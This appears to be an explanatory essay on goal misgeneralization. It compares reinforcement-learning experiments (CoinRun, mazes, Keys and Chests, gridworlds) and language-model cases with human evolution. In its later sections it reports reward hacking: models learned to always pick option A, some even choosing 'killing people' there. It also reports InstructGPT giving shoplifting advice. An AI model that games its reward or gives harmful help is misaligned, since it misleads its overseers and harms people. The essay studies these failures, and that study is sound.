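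Sotala's view has some support in theoretical work on evolution. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four major definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each one fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. That would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. But fitness may still be useful as a description of what selection favours, and Sotala's critics replied on this point.

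One commenter replied that selection for fur and selection for fitness are, to some extent, two descriptions of one process. In a cold place, selection favours long fur, and if the animals move somewhere warm, it favours short fur. But one could equally say that selection favoured "long fur if cold, otherwise short" the whole time. At any moment, selection favours every trait that would give the same results in the current environment, and which one an animal ends up with depends largely on which is simplest. The same reasoning applies to the red-door maze, where the rewards fitted two rules and inductive bias determined which one the agent learned.

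In another exchange, a commenter suggested that training AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, might reward a tactic early on, while opponents are weak, and stop rewarding it once they learn to defend against it, even though the objective is to win throughout. Sotala replied that evolution reverses what it rewards more fundamentally. He gave the example of bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote, which spread while their rivals are vulnerable. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it, and later the antidote too, until making the toxin becomes advantageous again. Sotala compared this to rewarding a program for winning and then for losing, while the commenter thought it resembled a change of opponent.

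The critics have the stronger argument on this point. Sotala's keeper has his own standard, separate from the fitness it produces, but nature has no equivalent of the keeper. The common feature of the favoured traits, across all the reversals, is that their genes left more copies than the alternatives. Still, fitness fits the DeepMind definition better than the Langosco one. Shah and colleagues require only a function that rates overall performance, whereas the Langosco reward assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and fitness can't be assigned to a single step in a life.

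### An intended goal without a designer

The papers use "intended" more narrowly than in ordinary speech, where an intended goal needs somebody who intends it. For Langosco and colleagues, the intended objective is the training reward, and in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the scoring function determines the intended goal.

Shah and colleagues also distinguish between what the designers want, the objective they build in, and the objective that best describes how the system behaves. In these terms, goal misgeneralization is a mismatch between the second and third. Evolution has no designer whose wishes could differ from the built-in objective, so the condition that the feedback was correct is trivially met, and the lack of a designer does not rule humans out.

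Evolution's score is harder to identify than a programmed reward function. An engineer can read the function in the program's code, but one has to infer evolution's score from its results. A commenter in the debate noted that the history of life so far is what one would expect from a process that maximizes copies of genes in DNA, but also from one that counts copies in any medium that works like DNA, or copies inside accurate simulations. If people someday moved their minds into computers, the outcome might score zero by one of these standards and very high by another. Like Alice's assistant, anyone who tries to name evolution's objective has too few observations to determine the weights.

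### Training, testing and the ability to do better

Natural selection never stops, so human training has no end date. Shah and colleagues have the same problem with Tree Gridworld, a simulated forest in which an agent learns continually. At any given moment, they count all the agent's past experience as training data. If the same rule is applied to humans, the training data is the lives of everyone's ancestors and the test is the present.

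The definitions also require the present to differ from the past in a way that matters, and contraception is a weaker example of this than it seems. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* notes that forerunners of the condom are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal methods. Sotala adds that infanticide and fatal neglect have always limited family size. He cites evidence that foragers, for whom children are a burden, have fewer children than farmers, for whom children are an asset. He thinks people inherited a way of weighing such burdens and benefits, which again favours small families in rich societies.

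That may be right about the motives, but it does not show that conditions are the same. A forager who had another child in a bad year presumably put the older ones at risk, whereas most parents in rich countries could feed several more. If an inherited way of weighing costs leads both groups to have small families, it may have improved the foragers' fitness but not that of parents in rich countries. This is how a proxy goal behaves after a distribution shift.

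DeepMind's capability requirement is easier to meet. Modern adults understand heredity, can plan decades ahead and have access to fertility medicine, and some already seem to make having descendants a deliberate goal. The same post mentions the old nobility, which talked of bloodlines. If instruction or payment counts as quick tuning for a person, many people could have far more children than they do. If only genetic change counts, nobody knows how quick the tuning would be.

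People's behaviour also fails to fit the goal of maximizing fitness. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes a hypothetical offer to kill you now and replace you with an entity that uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. A being whose behaviour was consistent with that goal would accept at once. The essay relies on readers finding the offer abhorrent, and few would dispute that most people would refuse.

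It is less clear what other goal their behaviour fits. Humans would almost certainly count as agents under the Langosco test, although nobody could carry out the computation. One of Sotala's commenters observed that breathing and blinking are closer to fixed routines, whereas curiosity and altruism leave people to work out what to do. For their own examples, Shah and colleagues required the system to score close to the best possible on some non-trivial task. No such task is obvious for humans, who like rich food but also diet. Alice's assistant had only three features, whereas a weighted mixture of human goals could include food, love, status and much else. With enough features, some set of weights will fit any life.

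### Is human fitness low?

The post "Evolution Solved Alignment" argues that humans have not failed. It treats the expected result for a great ape species as a mild success and scores humans more than 10,000 times higher. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, reports that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of total mammal biomass. The post argues that failure would have meant extinction, and that archaeologists would find the ruins of species that became intelligent and then stopped reproducing, but have found none.

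Several replies objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large numbers as such. The user TekhneMakre gave an example with two genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but every copy of A makes the entire species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. Gene A takes over and gene B disappears, even if the species dies out as a result.

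Invented numbers make this concrete. Let carriers of A have 5% more offspring than non-carriers, whatever the state of the species. If p is the share of A in one generation and p′ its share in the next, then

p′/(1 − p′) = 1.05 × p/(1 − p),

and A goes from 1% to 99% in about 190 generations. Suppose that by the time everyone carries it, A has cut everyone's reproduction by 20%. A population that used to replace itself exactly now changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84, so it shrinks by 16% per generation while A remains a complete success by relative frequency.

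TekhneMakre added that the example depends on a habitat with a fixed capacity, and that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers while a species still has room to grow. The post's author replied that species compete with each other, as genes do, and that a gene as harmful as A creates pressure for defences against it. TekhneMakre answered that selection among genes within a species is far stronger, and that anyone who declares an extreme outcome of a search to be its target will never find a misalignment. This last objection is a good one, because the size of the human population is no evidence that selection favoured size.

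If fitness is measured by relative frequency, however, particular people or genes can do badly on it but a species cannot, because relative fitness averages exactly 1 across a whole population by definition.

Absolute numbers do not show a clear failure either. Another commenter put world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable. The human population grew very slowly for most of prehistory, so the average woman then had only a little over two children who survived to reproduce. By that comparison, people today do no worse than their ancestors did in "training".

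Arguing that humans score low therefore requires comparing the number of children people raise with the number they could raise. Wealth and medicine have greatly increased the second number, but families in many rich countries have become smaller. Neither paper specifies a baseline for "low" reward or for performing a task "well", so the definitions allow this comparison. By this standard, a person who could have had many children but chooses to have few or none meets the Langosco definition and probably the DeepMind one, though there is some doubt about which other goal to name. The human species meets neither definition if judged by the size of its population.

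Some commenters expected the shortfall to correct itself, because groups that have few children will shrink and the inclinations of people who have more children will spread. Others replied that culture now changes much faster than genes, and that no community has avoided the fall in birth rates that comes with economic development.

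## What did the game and gridworld experiments show?

The agents in the two papers are much easier to judge than people, because each was trained with a reward that its programmers wrote down.

Langosco and colleagues adapted their games from Procgen, a benchmark of arcade-style video games. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't do well by memorizing a few of them, and the agent sees only the game's pixels. Most agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. The agent's network has two outputs, an *actor* that chooses the next move and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses that estimate to judge whether a move turned out better or worse than expected.

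### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. For the test, the team moved it to random places that the agent could still reach. The agent avoided obstacles as well as before but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its proxy goal was to reach the end, which in training also meant reaching the coin.

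Koch and colleagues then trained more agents in games that placed the coin at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. They tested the agents on levels with random coins and counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, and goal failures, in which it missed the coin but finished the level. Goal failures became rarer as the share of random coins in training rose, and they were already much rarer at 2%, or about 2,000 levels in 100,000.

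That is an easy fix, but only for a designer who already suspects that the coin might not always be at the end of the level. According to *Goal Misgeneralization*, a core difficulty is that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before they deploy a system.

The DeepMind team repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network that had some memory of earlier frames. It averaged the results over ten training runs and found the same failure. The Langosco team had varied the coin's position by placing it anywhere in the level in a few cases. The DeepMind team also tried keeping the coin near the end in every case while varying the exact spot. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins wherever they were.

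The two papers differ slightly on how little the coin matters to an agent that has always found it at the end of the level. Such an agent will hit some coins by accident as it runs past, and testing it with an invisible coin shows how often this happens. Shah and colleagues found that their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that it ignored the coin completely. The Langosco team's agent missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so seeing the coin must have affected its behavior. The statement in that team's preprint that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely" was therefore a little too strong. The teams used different algorithms and networks, which may explain the difference.

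Even the goal "reach the end of the level" turned out to be ambiguous. The Langosco team mapped which pixels most affected the critic's estimate. The wall at the end of the level had a large effect, but the coin only occasionally did. The maps alone could not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat, and the team relied only on the size of each effect because the sign was often hard to interpret. If the actor was also aiming for the wall, the agent should have stopped there. But when the agent could pass through the wall, it did so in all 114 cases and kept going. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

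In ordinary levels the actor's and critic's proxies lead to the same place, so nothing in training pushed them to agree. This makes it hard to name a single goal for the network. The papers define goals by behaviour, so by their definitions the actor's goal is the network's, but someone who looked inside the network for a goal might have found the critic's first.

### Corners and colours

The first of the two maze experiments has the same structure as CoinRun. In training, a piece of cheese is always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese is somewhere else, the agent still goes to the corner and ignores the cheese. Koch and colleagues think the agent learned the position in both games because a position is simple in terms of actions. Always going right takes less working out than finding a yellow object and going to it.

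Keeping an object in one corner during training does not always produce goal misgeneralization. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree that a person can read. The agent trained in a small grid with the goal always in the top right corner and lava always in the same place, and its rules solved that grid without encoding a general way to reach the goal. The paper argues that a reader can spot this flaw in the tree before running any test. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck and did not competently reach anything, so the 2022 definitions would probably class this as a failure of capability.

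In the second maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line placed at random, then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem, which matched the training object in colour but not shape, 89% of the time (n = 102). In the 2021 version, the agent was trained on a yellow gem and tested with a yellow star and a red gem, and it also preferred the matching colour. The preprint notes that going to the star is undesirable if the agent was supposed to collect gems, but the training reward did not specify whether it was, so neither choice is a mistake in itself.

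Koch and colleagues attributed the agent's choice of the yellow gem over the red line to inductive bias, which might suggest that such networks favour colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to test this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed that the original program shrinks the picture before the agent sees it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The agent may therefore have chosen the gem because it often couldn't see the line. So they built a simpler maze with objects in pure colours that stayed visible, and their first agent still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

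They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and the levels it trains on. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still went for the gem.

The proposed explanation depends on how computers store pictures. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either the red numbers or the green ones, and training rewards both equally. An agent that relies on red has trouble seeing a green line, so it goes to the gem. Agents that rely on green see both objects, and these seem to be the ones that went for the line.

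To check this, the researchers made the backgrounds black and offered a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line only moderately well (R² = 0.56, or just over half of the variation). Colour channel probably explains most of the agents' choices, but not all of them.

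The agent's goal is therefore harder to describe than "yellow things" suggests. The proxy may be something like "high numbers in the red channel", which has no everyday name, and a different random seed may produce a different proxy. Of another 512 agents trained on a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable.

### Keys and Chests

This game is the experiment closest to the evolution example, and the 2021 preprint made that connection. Matthew Barnett suggested the idea for it in 2019, and the team built it by adapting the Procgen game Heist.

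The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches, and it opens any chest it reaches while holding a key, which uses up one key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. In training, there are twice as many chests as keys. At test, that ratio is reversed, but the rules and the reward stay the same.

To see what the agent has to learn, take an invented training level with 4 keys and 8 chests. Every key is worth picking up because there will always be a chest for it to open. In general, one more key is useful only if

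keys in hand < chests still closed.

In training this condition always holds. The agent never has more than 4 keys, and 4 chests remain closed even after it has used them all. So an agent that takes every key it sees does just as well as one that first checks whether it needs another. In a test level with 8 keys and 4 chests, the condition fails as soon as the agent holds enough keys for the remaining chests. An agent that checks would then open the chests, while one that takes every key will also collect the 4 extra keys, which are worth nothing.

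The trained agent behaved like the second kind, routinely going out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Koch and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This proxy did not perfectly match the reward even in training, since an agent that only collected keys would have earned nothing. In the coin experiment, by contrast, reaching the end of the level always matched getting the coin during training.

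The failure was also milder than in CoinRun. The agent did open chests, and collecting surplus keys mainly delayed it. The training algorithm discounts reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 100-step detour before a chest reduces the value of that chest to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Occasionally, though, the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory in the top right corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests closed.

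Average reward was much lower on the test levels than on the training levels. This gap is a little hard to interpret because in training the maximum reward depends on the number of keys, while at test it depends on the number of chests. The agent's behaviour is clearer evidence of the proxy goal.

The parts of the game correspond to the story about rich food as follows:

| Keys and Chests | Human evolution |
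|---|---|
| Reward for opening chests | Fitness |
| Keys, which the agent needs to open chests | Rich food, which people needed to survive and raise children |
| Few keys in training | Little rich food in the ancestral environment |
| Many keys at test | Plenty of rich food in modern societies |
| The agent collects keys it has no use for | People eat more than is good for them |

In both cases, the learner pursues something that is only a means to what the outer process selects for. While the means is scarce, more of it is always better, so the learner never needs to find out when to stop. This similarity is more specific than the general claim that proxies can fail.

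The game doesn't fully match the human example, though. The test levels make keys more common and chests scarcer, and Koch and colleagues say the proxy fails when chests are "no longer easily available". Rich food became plentiful for humans without a comparable shortage of chances to have children. The harm also differs, because surplus food damages the eater's body while a spare key only wastes time. The game would need keys that slow the agent down to reproduce that harm.

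The game also has nothing like contraception. A key always opens a chest, so the agent's proxy never stops being useful in itself. A fake key that looks real but opens nothing would be a closer analogue. The icons in the inventory come closest, since they look like keys but can't earn the agent any reward. However, the agent chased them only occasionally, and the team did not plan that part of the experiment.

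Finally, the agent never received any reward for picking up a key, whereas food is directly pleasant to eat. The researchers also made keys plentiful by rearranging the levels, while humans made food plentiful themselves by growing sugar cane and building supermarkets.

### Agents that change their own surroundings

The DeepMind paper includes two gridworlds (games on a small grid of squares) in which the agent's own behaviour creates the new situation. In this respect, they resemble Yudkowsky's account of human history more than Keys and Chests does.

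Monster Gridworld is a 14 by 14 grid that starts with 5 monsters, 5 shields and 5 apples. The agent gets +1 for collecting an apple and -1 for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield, and there is no penalty. The sensible policy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely saw a grid without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about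 the rate of an agent moving at random.

The rewards in this game contained the information needed to learn the right goal. Even in short episodes, the agents ate some apples and got a point for each, and they never got a point for a shield. They still learned to overvalue shields because agents that did so could do well in 25 steps. The agents ended up somewhere between preferring shields only when monsters were present and always preferring them.

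In Tree Gridworld, the agent gets a point for each tree it chops down on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. New trees appear faster when more trees are standing. With n trees out of a maximum of 10, the chance of a new one is

r = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n)/log 11).

The chance that a new tree appears at each step is about 29% with 9 trees left, about 9% with 1 tree, and one in a million with none. If an agent cuts down the last tree, the next one therefore takes about a million steps to appear on average.

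The agent learns continually while it runs in 256 copies of the forest. At first it moves at random and rarely chops anything, so the forests stay full. As it improves, its reward rises, and it has no reason yet to hold back. It then chops down the last trees in most of the forests and earns almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learns to stop chopping when only 1 to 3 trees are left, and the forests recover. By the end it chops only when there are at least 7 trees, and most forests have between 6 and 9. In a version where trees cannot grow back once a forest is empty, the agent never recovers.

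The paper interprets the agent just before the collapse as having the goal of chopping trees as fast as possible. This is the loosest example of goal misgeneralization among the DeepMind team's gridworlds, because the agent could equally well have been ignorant of what happens when trees run out. It did learn this once it had experienced it and could recover. Still, the example shows more clearly than any of the Procgen games how growing skill can take an agent out of the conditions in which its habits worked.

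### Following the anti-expert

Nobody designed the DeepMind paper's 3D-world example to fail. The agent came from earlier research on cultural transmission, the learning of skills from others. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next, and it received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one. In training, a bot sometimes accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent could follow it instead of finding the order by trial and error. The bot disappeared at random during an episode, and the agent learned to remember the order and continue alone.

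For the test, Shah and colleagues replaced this expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the worst possible order and stays for the whole episode. The agent followed it from one penalty to the next, steering around obstacles throughout, and scored far below an agent moving at random. It could see its past rewards, so in principle it could have noticed the problem and started exploring. When the team instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that gets stuck loses little reward, and one that moves at random usually earns 0 or 1, so the agent's competence at following the anti-expert made the outcome worse.

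Following the bot earned no reward, but the agent also had to predict the bot's position relative to its own, as an extra task that helped it learn. This weakens the example slightly, because the training pushed the agent to attend to the bot. The researchers who built the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn whom to copy.

### How rare can the informative levels be?

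More varied training fixed the failure in CoinRun and in Monster Gridworld, but neither result shows how much variety an agent needs in general. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including David Krueger from the Langosco paper, studied that question directly in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy goal can lead to a worse result on the true goal, and α is the share of such levels in training.

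Their first theorem explains why a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and the share of distinguishing levels, α, is 1%. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly and fails in every distinguishing level has an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so if it stops within 0.01 of the optimum, this agent is an acceptable result. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such an agent, because it deliberately leaves out inductive bias.

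The remedy they propose is to stop drawing levels at random. For a policy π in a level θ, they define regret as

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected reward. Regret is the amount by which the policy falls short of the best that any policy could do in that level. An adversary then chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. The agent in the example loses 0.01 on average over random levels, but it might lose 1 in the levels that the adversary would pick. The second theorem says that a policy within a margin ε of the best possible against a perfect adversary stays within ε of the optimum on any later mixture of the same levels.

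This guarantee depends on two generous assumptions. The designers must be able to create the distinguishing levels during training, though they don't need to know which levels those are, and the reward must be correct in those levels.

The researchers built three gridworlds similar to the Langosco team's games. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The third is a new version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. An agent can open at most 3 chests in both kinds of level, so rewards are easier to compare than in the original. The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100% for comparison.

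With randomly drawn levels, the agent misgeneralized in the corner game and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. The Langosco team had needed only 2% in CoinRun, so the amount evidently depends a lot on the game.

The adversarial methods generally needed a smaller share of distinguishing levels. In the corner game, all of them worked at 1%, and some worked at even lower shares. The simpler adversary stores levels and replays those with the highest regret. A stronger one, ACCEL, also makes small changes to these levels to create new ones. When ACCEL could calculate the true regret with a special-purpose solver, it prevented the failure in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tested. At zero, it could succeed only if its changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

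A designer usually has no such solver and must estimate regret. The researchers' estimate treats the highest reward an agent has ever earned in a level as the highest possible. This failed in Keys and Chests because chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom does well there by chance and the highest recorded reward stays low. The estimated regret is then low too, and the adversary skips exactly the levels that the agent needs. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than randomly drawn levels. The remedy was thus hardest to apply in the experiment that most resembles the evolution example.

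Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work on two other approaches. One gives the agent its task in words, and the other lets the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations, with a penalty for asking.

### What earlier training leaves behind

All these agents train on a single task. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents that learned one goal and then another. The agents moved through mazes of 8 by 8 squares to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and 96 had a second stage with a goal chosen from eight. The researchers then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one each agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Some pairs included objects with a colour or shapes that no agent had trained on.

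The agents chose between pairs of objects fairly consistently, although their training did not specify how to choose. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the chance of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

After the second stage, agents still valued the first goal's colour and shape, even when the new goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal.

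A simple model reproduces these effects. In the model, an object's score is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. All values start at 0, and each stage of training raises the goal's two values equally until the goal scores 1. After training on a red cross, red and cross are each worth 0.5. If the next goal is a red ring, it already scores 0.5 for being red, so training adds 0.25 each to red and ring. Red is then worth 0.75, ring 0.25 and cross still 0.5. A red cross now scores 1.25 and a red ring 1, so the agent would choose its old goal over its new one about 56% of the time.

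The researchers' full model also allows for the agent learning some features faster than others and confusing one with another. They extended the study to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted quite well what agents with two stages would choose. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation.

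In these mazes, shape mattered more than colour, the reverse of what the Langosco team found. Brown and Young attribute this to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, which process images in small patches. But the Langosco team also used a convolutional network, so the type of network alone can't determine which feature an agent prefers. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that the large number of related agents partly makes up for this, though Ramanauskas and Şimşek had shown that a new seed can reverse an agent's preference.

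## What did the language-model cases show?

Two of the DeepMind paper's five main examples involve language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on a very large amount of writing. The team prompted one model and took the other's answer from an earlier paper, without training either model for these examples.

### Gopher asks "What's 6?"

Gopher is a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The team's prompt described a computer system that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3, asks for the value of any unknown, and gives the answer once it has all the values. Ten example dialogues followed, each with exactly two unknowns. In each, the computer asked for one value, then the other, then gave the result.

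Gopher then had to continue a new dialogue with zero to three unknowns. For each number, the team randomly generated 100 prompts and measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or an answer. Gopher generally asked for the values it needed when there were one or three unknowns, but it also asked a question when there were none. For example, when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied that 6 was 6, it correctly answered 8. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes the unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

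The results for one and three unknowns show that Gopher had not simply learned to ask two questions. It may still have learned to begin with a question, since the computer's first line was a question in all ten dialogues. The instructions were not at fault, because the prompt mentioned expressions with "zero or more" unknown variables.

The team started from the idea that a system that has to gather information to do a task may learn to gather it for its own sake. This is the same pattern as in Keys and Chests.

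But Gopher is a weak parallel to human evolution because no process selected it for its answers to these problems. Its parameters stayed the same throughout. Earlier training had set them by rewarding good predictions of the next piece of text, and a question may have been a good prediction, since all ten dialogues began with one. Gopher did badly on the task the team had in mind, but it may not have done badly on the objective that had shaped it, whereas a couple who choose to have no children do badly on the measure that shaped their genes.

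The ten dialogues are more like a morning's experience than like evolution. A new clerk who has watched ten customers leave two boxes blank on a form might ask the eleventh for a detail that is already there. The habit may last only until someone corrects him. Gopher's behavior lasted only as long as the prompt, whereas people inherit a taste for sugar and keep it for life.

The Gopher example also fits the paper's definition a little awkwardly. The definition mentions a better prompt as one form of the quick tuning that shows what a model can already do, but here the prompt is the training. Still, the example supports the modest claim that the failure is not limited to reinforcement learning. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's public summary of the research, uses the example to make that claim.

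### InstructGPT and the shoplifting question

OpenAI made InstructGPT by further training its model GPT-3 to be helpful, truthful and harmless. In this kind of training, people called labelers compare different answers to the same question. A separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward.

When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with more questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical advice on stealing. The DeepMind team speculates that InstructGPT's training had included few harmful questions. For harmless questions, an informative answer is also helpful and harmless, so the goal "be informative" would have earned as much reward as the one OpenAI intended.

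This is a good example of goal misgeneralization only if the training feedback was correct, and it may not have been. OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so they may have preferred the advice on stealing to a refusal. In that case, InstructGPT was doing what its training rewarded. An InstructGPT researcher guessed, in a private exchange with the DeepMind team, that the rewards for such answers were quite noisy because labelers disagreed.

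For this reason, the DeepMind paper calls InstructGPT only a "possible example". This is not entirely consistent with the paper's related-work section, which counts InstructGPT and the agent that followed the anti-expert as two examples found "in the wild", meaning that nobody designed them to fail. If InstructGPT does not count, that agent is the only such example among the five.

The team suggests classifying InstructGPT's answer by asking what the labelers would have done if the model had politely declined to respond. The answer is goal misgeneralization if they would have preferred the refusal, and specification gaming if they would have preferred the advice.

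Noisy feedback can make this a close call. In the usual method, if a share p of labelers prefers the advice to a refusal, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly gives

reward(advice) − reward(refusal) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.55, the advice gets about 0.2 more reward than the refusal, and with p = 0.45 it gets about 0.2 less. InstructGPT might give the same answer either way, but the case would move from one category to the other if one labeler in ten changed their mind. The labelers may also never have seen a refusal to this question, in which case the reward model would have had to extrapolate from their other choices. The DeepMind team expects such cases to become harder to classify as systems grow more complicated, because it will be harder both to analyse the feedback that was given and to work out what feedback would have been given where there was none.

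### Putting the same question to human evolution

In the human case, natural selection takes the place of the labelers. If a woman today uses contraception and has no children, the corresponding question is whether selection would have favoured not using it.

If the genome is the trained system and fitness is the score, the answer is usually yes, because without contraception she would probably have had more children. By this test her behaviour is goal misgeneralization. But the test is meant to find out whether feedback was faulty, and fitness can't be faulty feedback about fitness. Any behaviour that lowers fitness passes, so the test only checks whether her fitness is low.

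Even then, the answer is hard to check, because nobody can observe the descendants of children who were never born. Researchers can compare large groups of people with different family sizes, but those groups will differ in many other ways too. With a language model, a researcher could at least show labelers a polite refusal and ask them about it.

The classification can also change if the brain is treated as the trained system and pleasure as its reward. Eating ice cream on a full stomach then earns more reward than declining it, so it counts as specification gaming, as InstructGPT's advice on stealing would if labelers had preferred it. A love of ice cream can therefore be goal misgeneralization at the level of genes and specification gaming at the level of a single life. The InstructGPT case is ambiguous because the record of its feedback is incomplete, but a complete record would not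 resolve the human case.

### Later experiments with correct feedback

Much of the later discussion still relies on simple games. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert review, illustrates goal misgeneralization with the coin game. Brown and Young give the many training stages of current AI systems as a reason for their research, but they ran their experiments on maze agents. But at least two studies from 2026 trained language models on correct feedback that fitted more than one rule.

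*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) is the closer of the two to the 2022 game experiments. The researchers turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the right answer at option A. They then used reinforcement learning to train ten models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, rewarding correct choices and the required format. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

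On 135 new questions with shuffled options, many of the models trained with the answer at A kept choosing A. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chose it 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, about the same as always answering A. When trained on shuffled options, it scored about 67%. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, so the same rewards led different models to learn different rules.

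Some models could still do the mathematics even when they chose the wrong answer. In one problem, juice box C costs 11 dollars and juice box B costs 9. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model worked out that the difference was 2, which was option D, and then chose A. Mishra and colleagues used another language model to judge how often correct reasoning came with a wrong choice. The rate for this Qwen model was 66%, compared with 6% after shuffled training. A stricter check, which only looked for the right number at the end of the reasoning, gave 19%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

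The habit of choosing A also spread beyond mathematics. The researchers asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. When killing was option A, the smaller Qwen model chose it in 84% of 50 attempts, compared with 4% before this training. When killing was option B, the model never chose it. The model had learned a habit of choosing A that was strong enough to override its usual answer, rather than a preference for killing. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, it still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A.

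This is the clearest language-model case here of a system learning the wrong rule from correct rewards. Mishra and colleagues call it an instance of goal misgeneralization, but it is less clear that the rule is a goal. Choosing A takes no skill, unlike running to the end of a CoinRun level, so it would hardly count as the non-trivial task that the DeepMind team required. Under the Langosco paper's test, a program that gives the same response to everything would probably count as a device.

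Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, gave models a less trivial cue to follow. They used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers, to train three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on common-sense questions. Each option had a note beside it, which was always "Reward: 5" for the correct option and "Reward: 0" for the others. Every answer the models were trained to reproduce was correct.

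When the researchers moved the high reward to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97 to 100% of the time, compared with 12 to 16% for models trained without the notes. The models trained with notes still answered 72 to 78% of the questions correctly on average when tested without them, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The effect was just as strong when the nonsense word "Florp" replaced "Reward" in both training and testing, so the models did not need to associate the word with approval.

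The amount of contrary evidence in training mattered, as it had in the gridworlds. On science questions, a model followed misleading notes 95% of the time if the notes in training had always been right, but only 5% of the time if they had been right half the time. On mathematics questions without notes, models trained with notes that were always right scored between 32 and 41%, while models trained with notes that were right half the time scored over 80%. The lower accuracy looks partly like a loss of ability, which the definitions of goal misgeneralization exclude.

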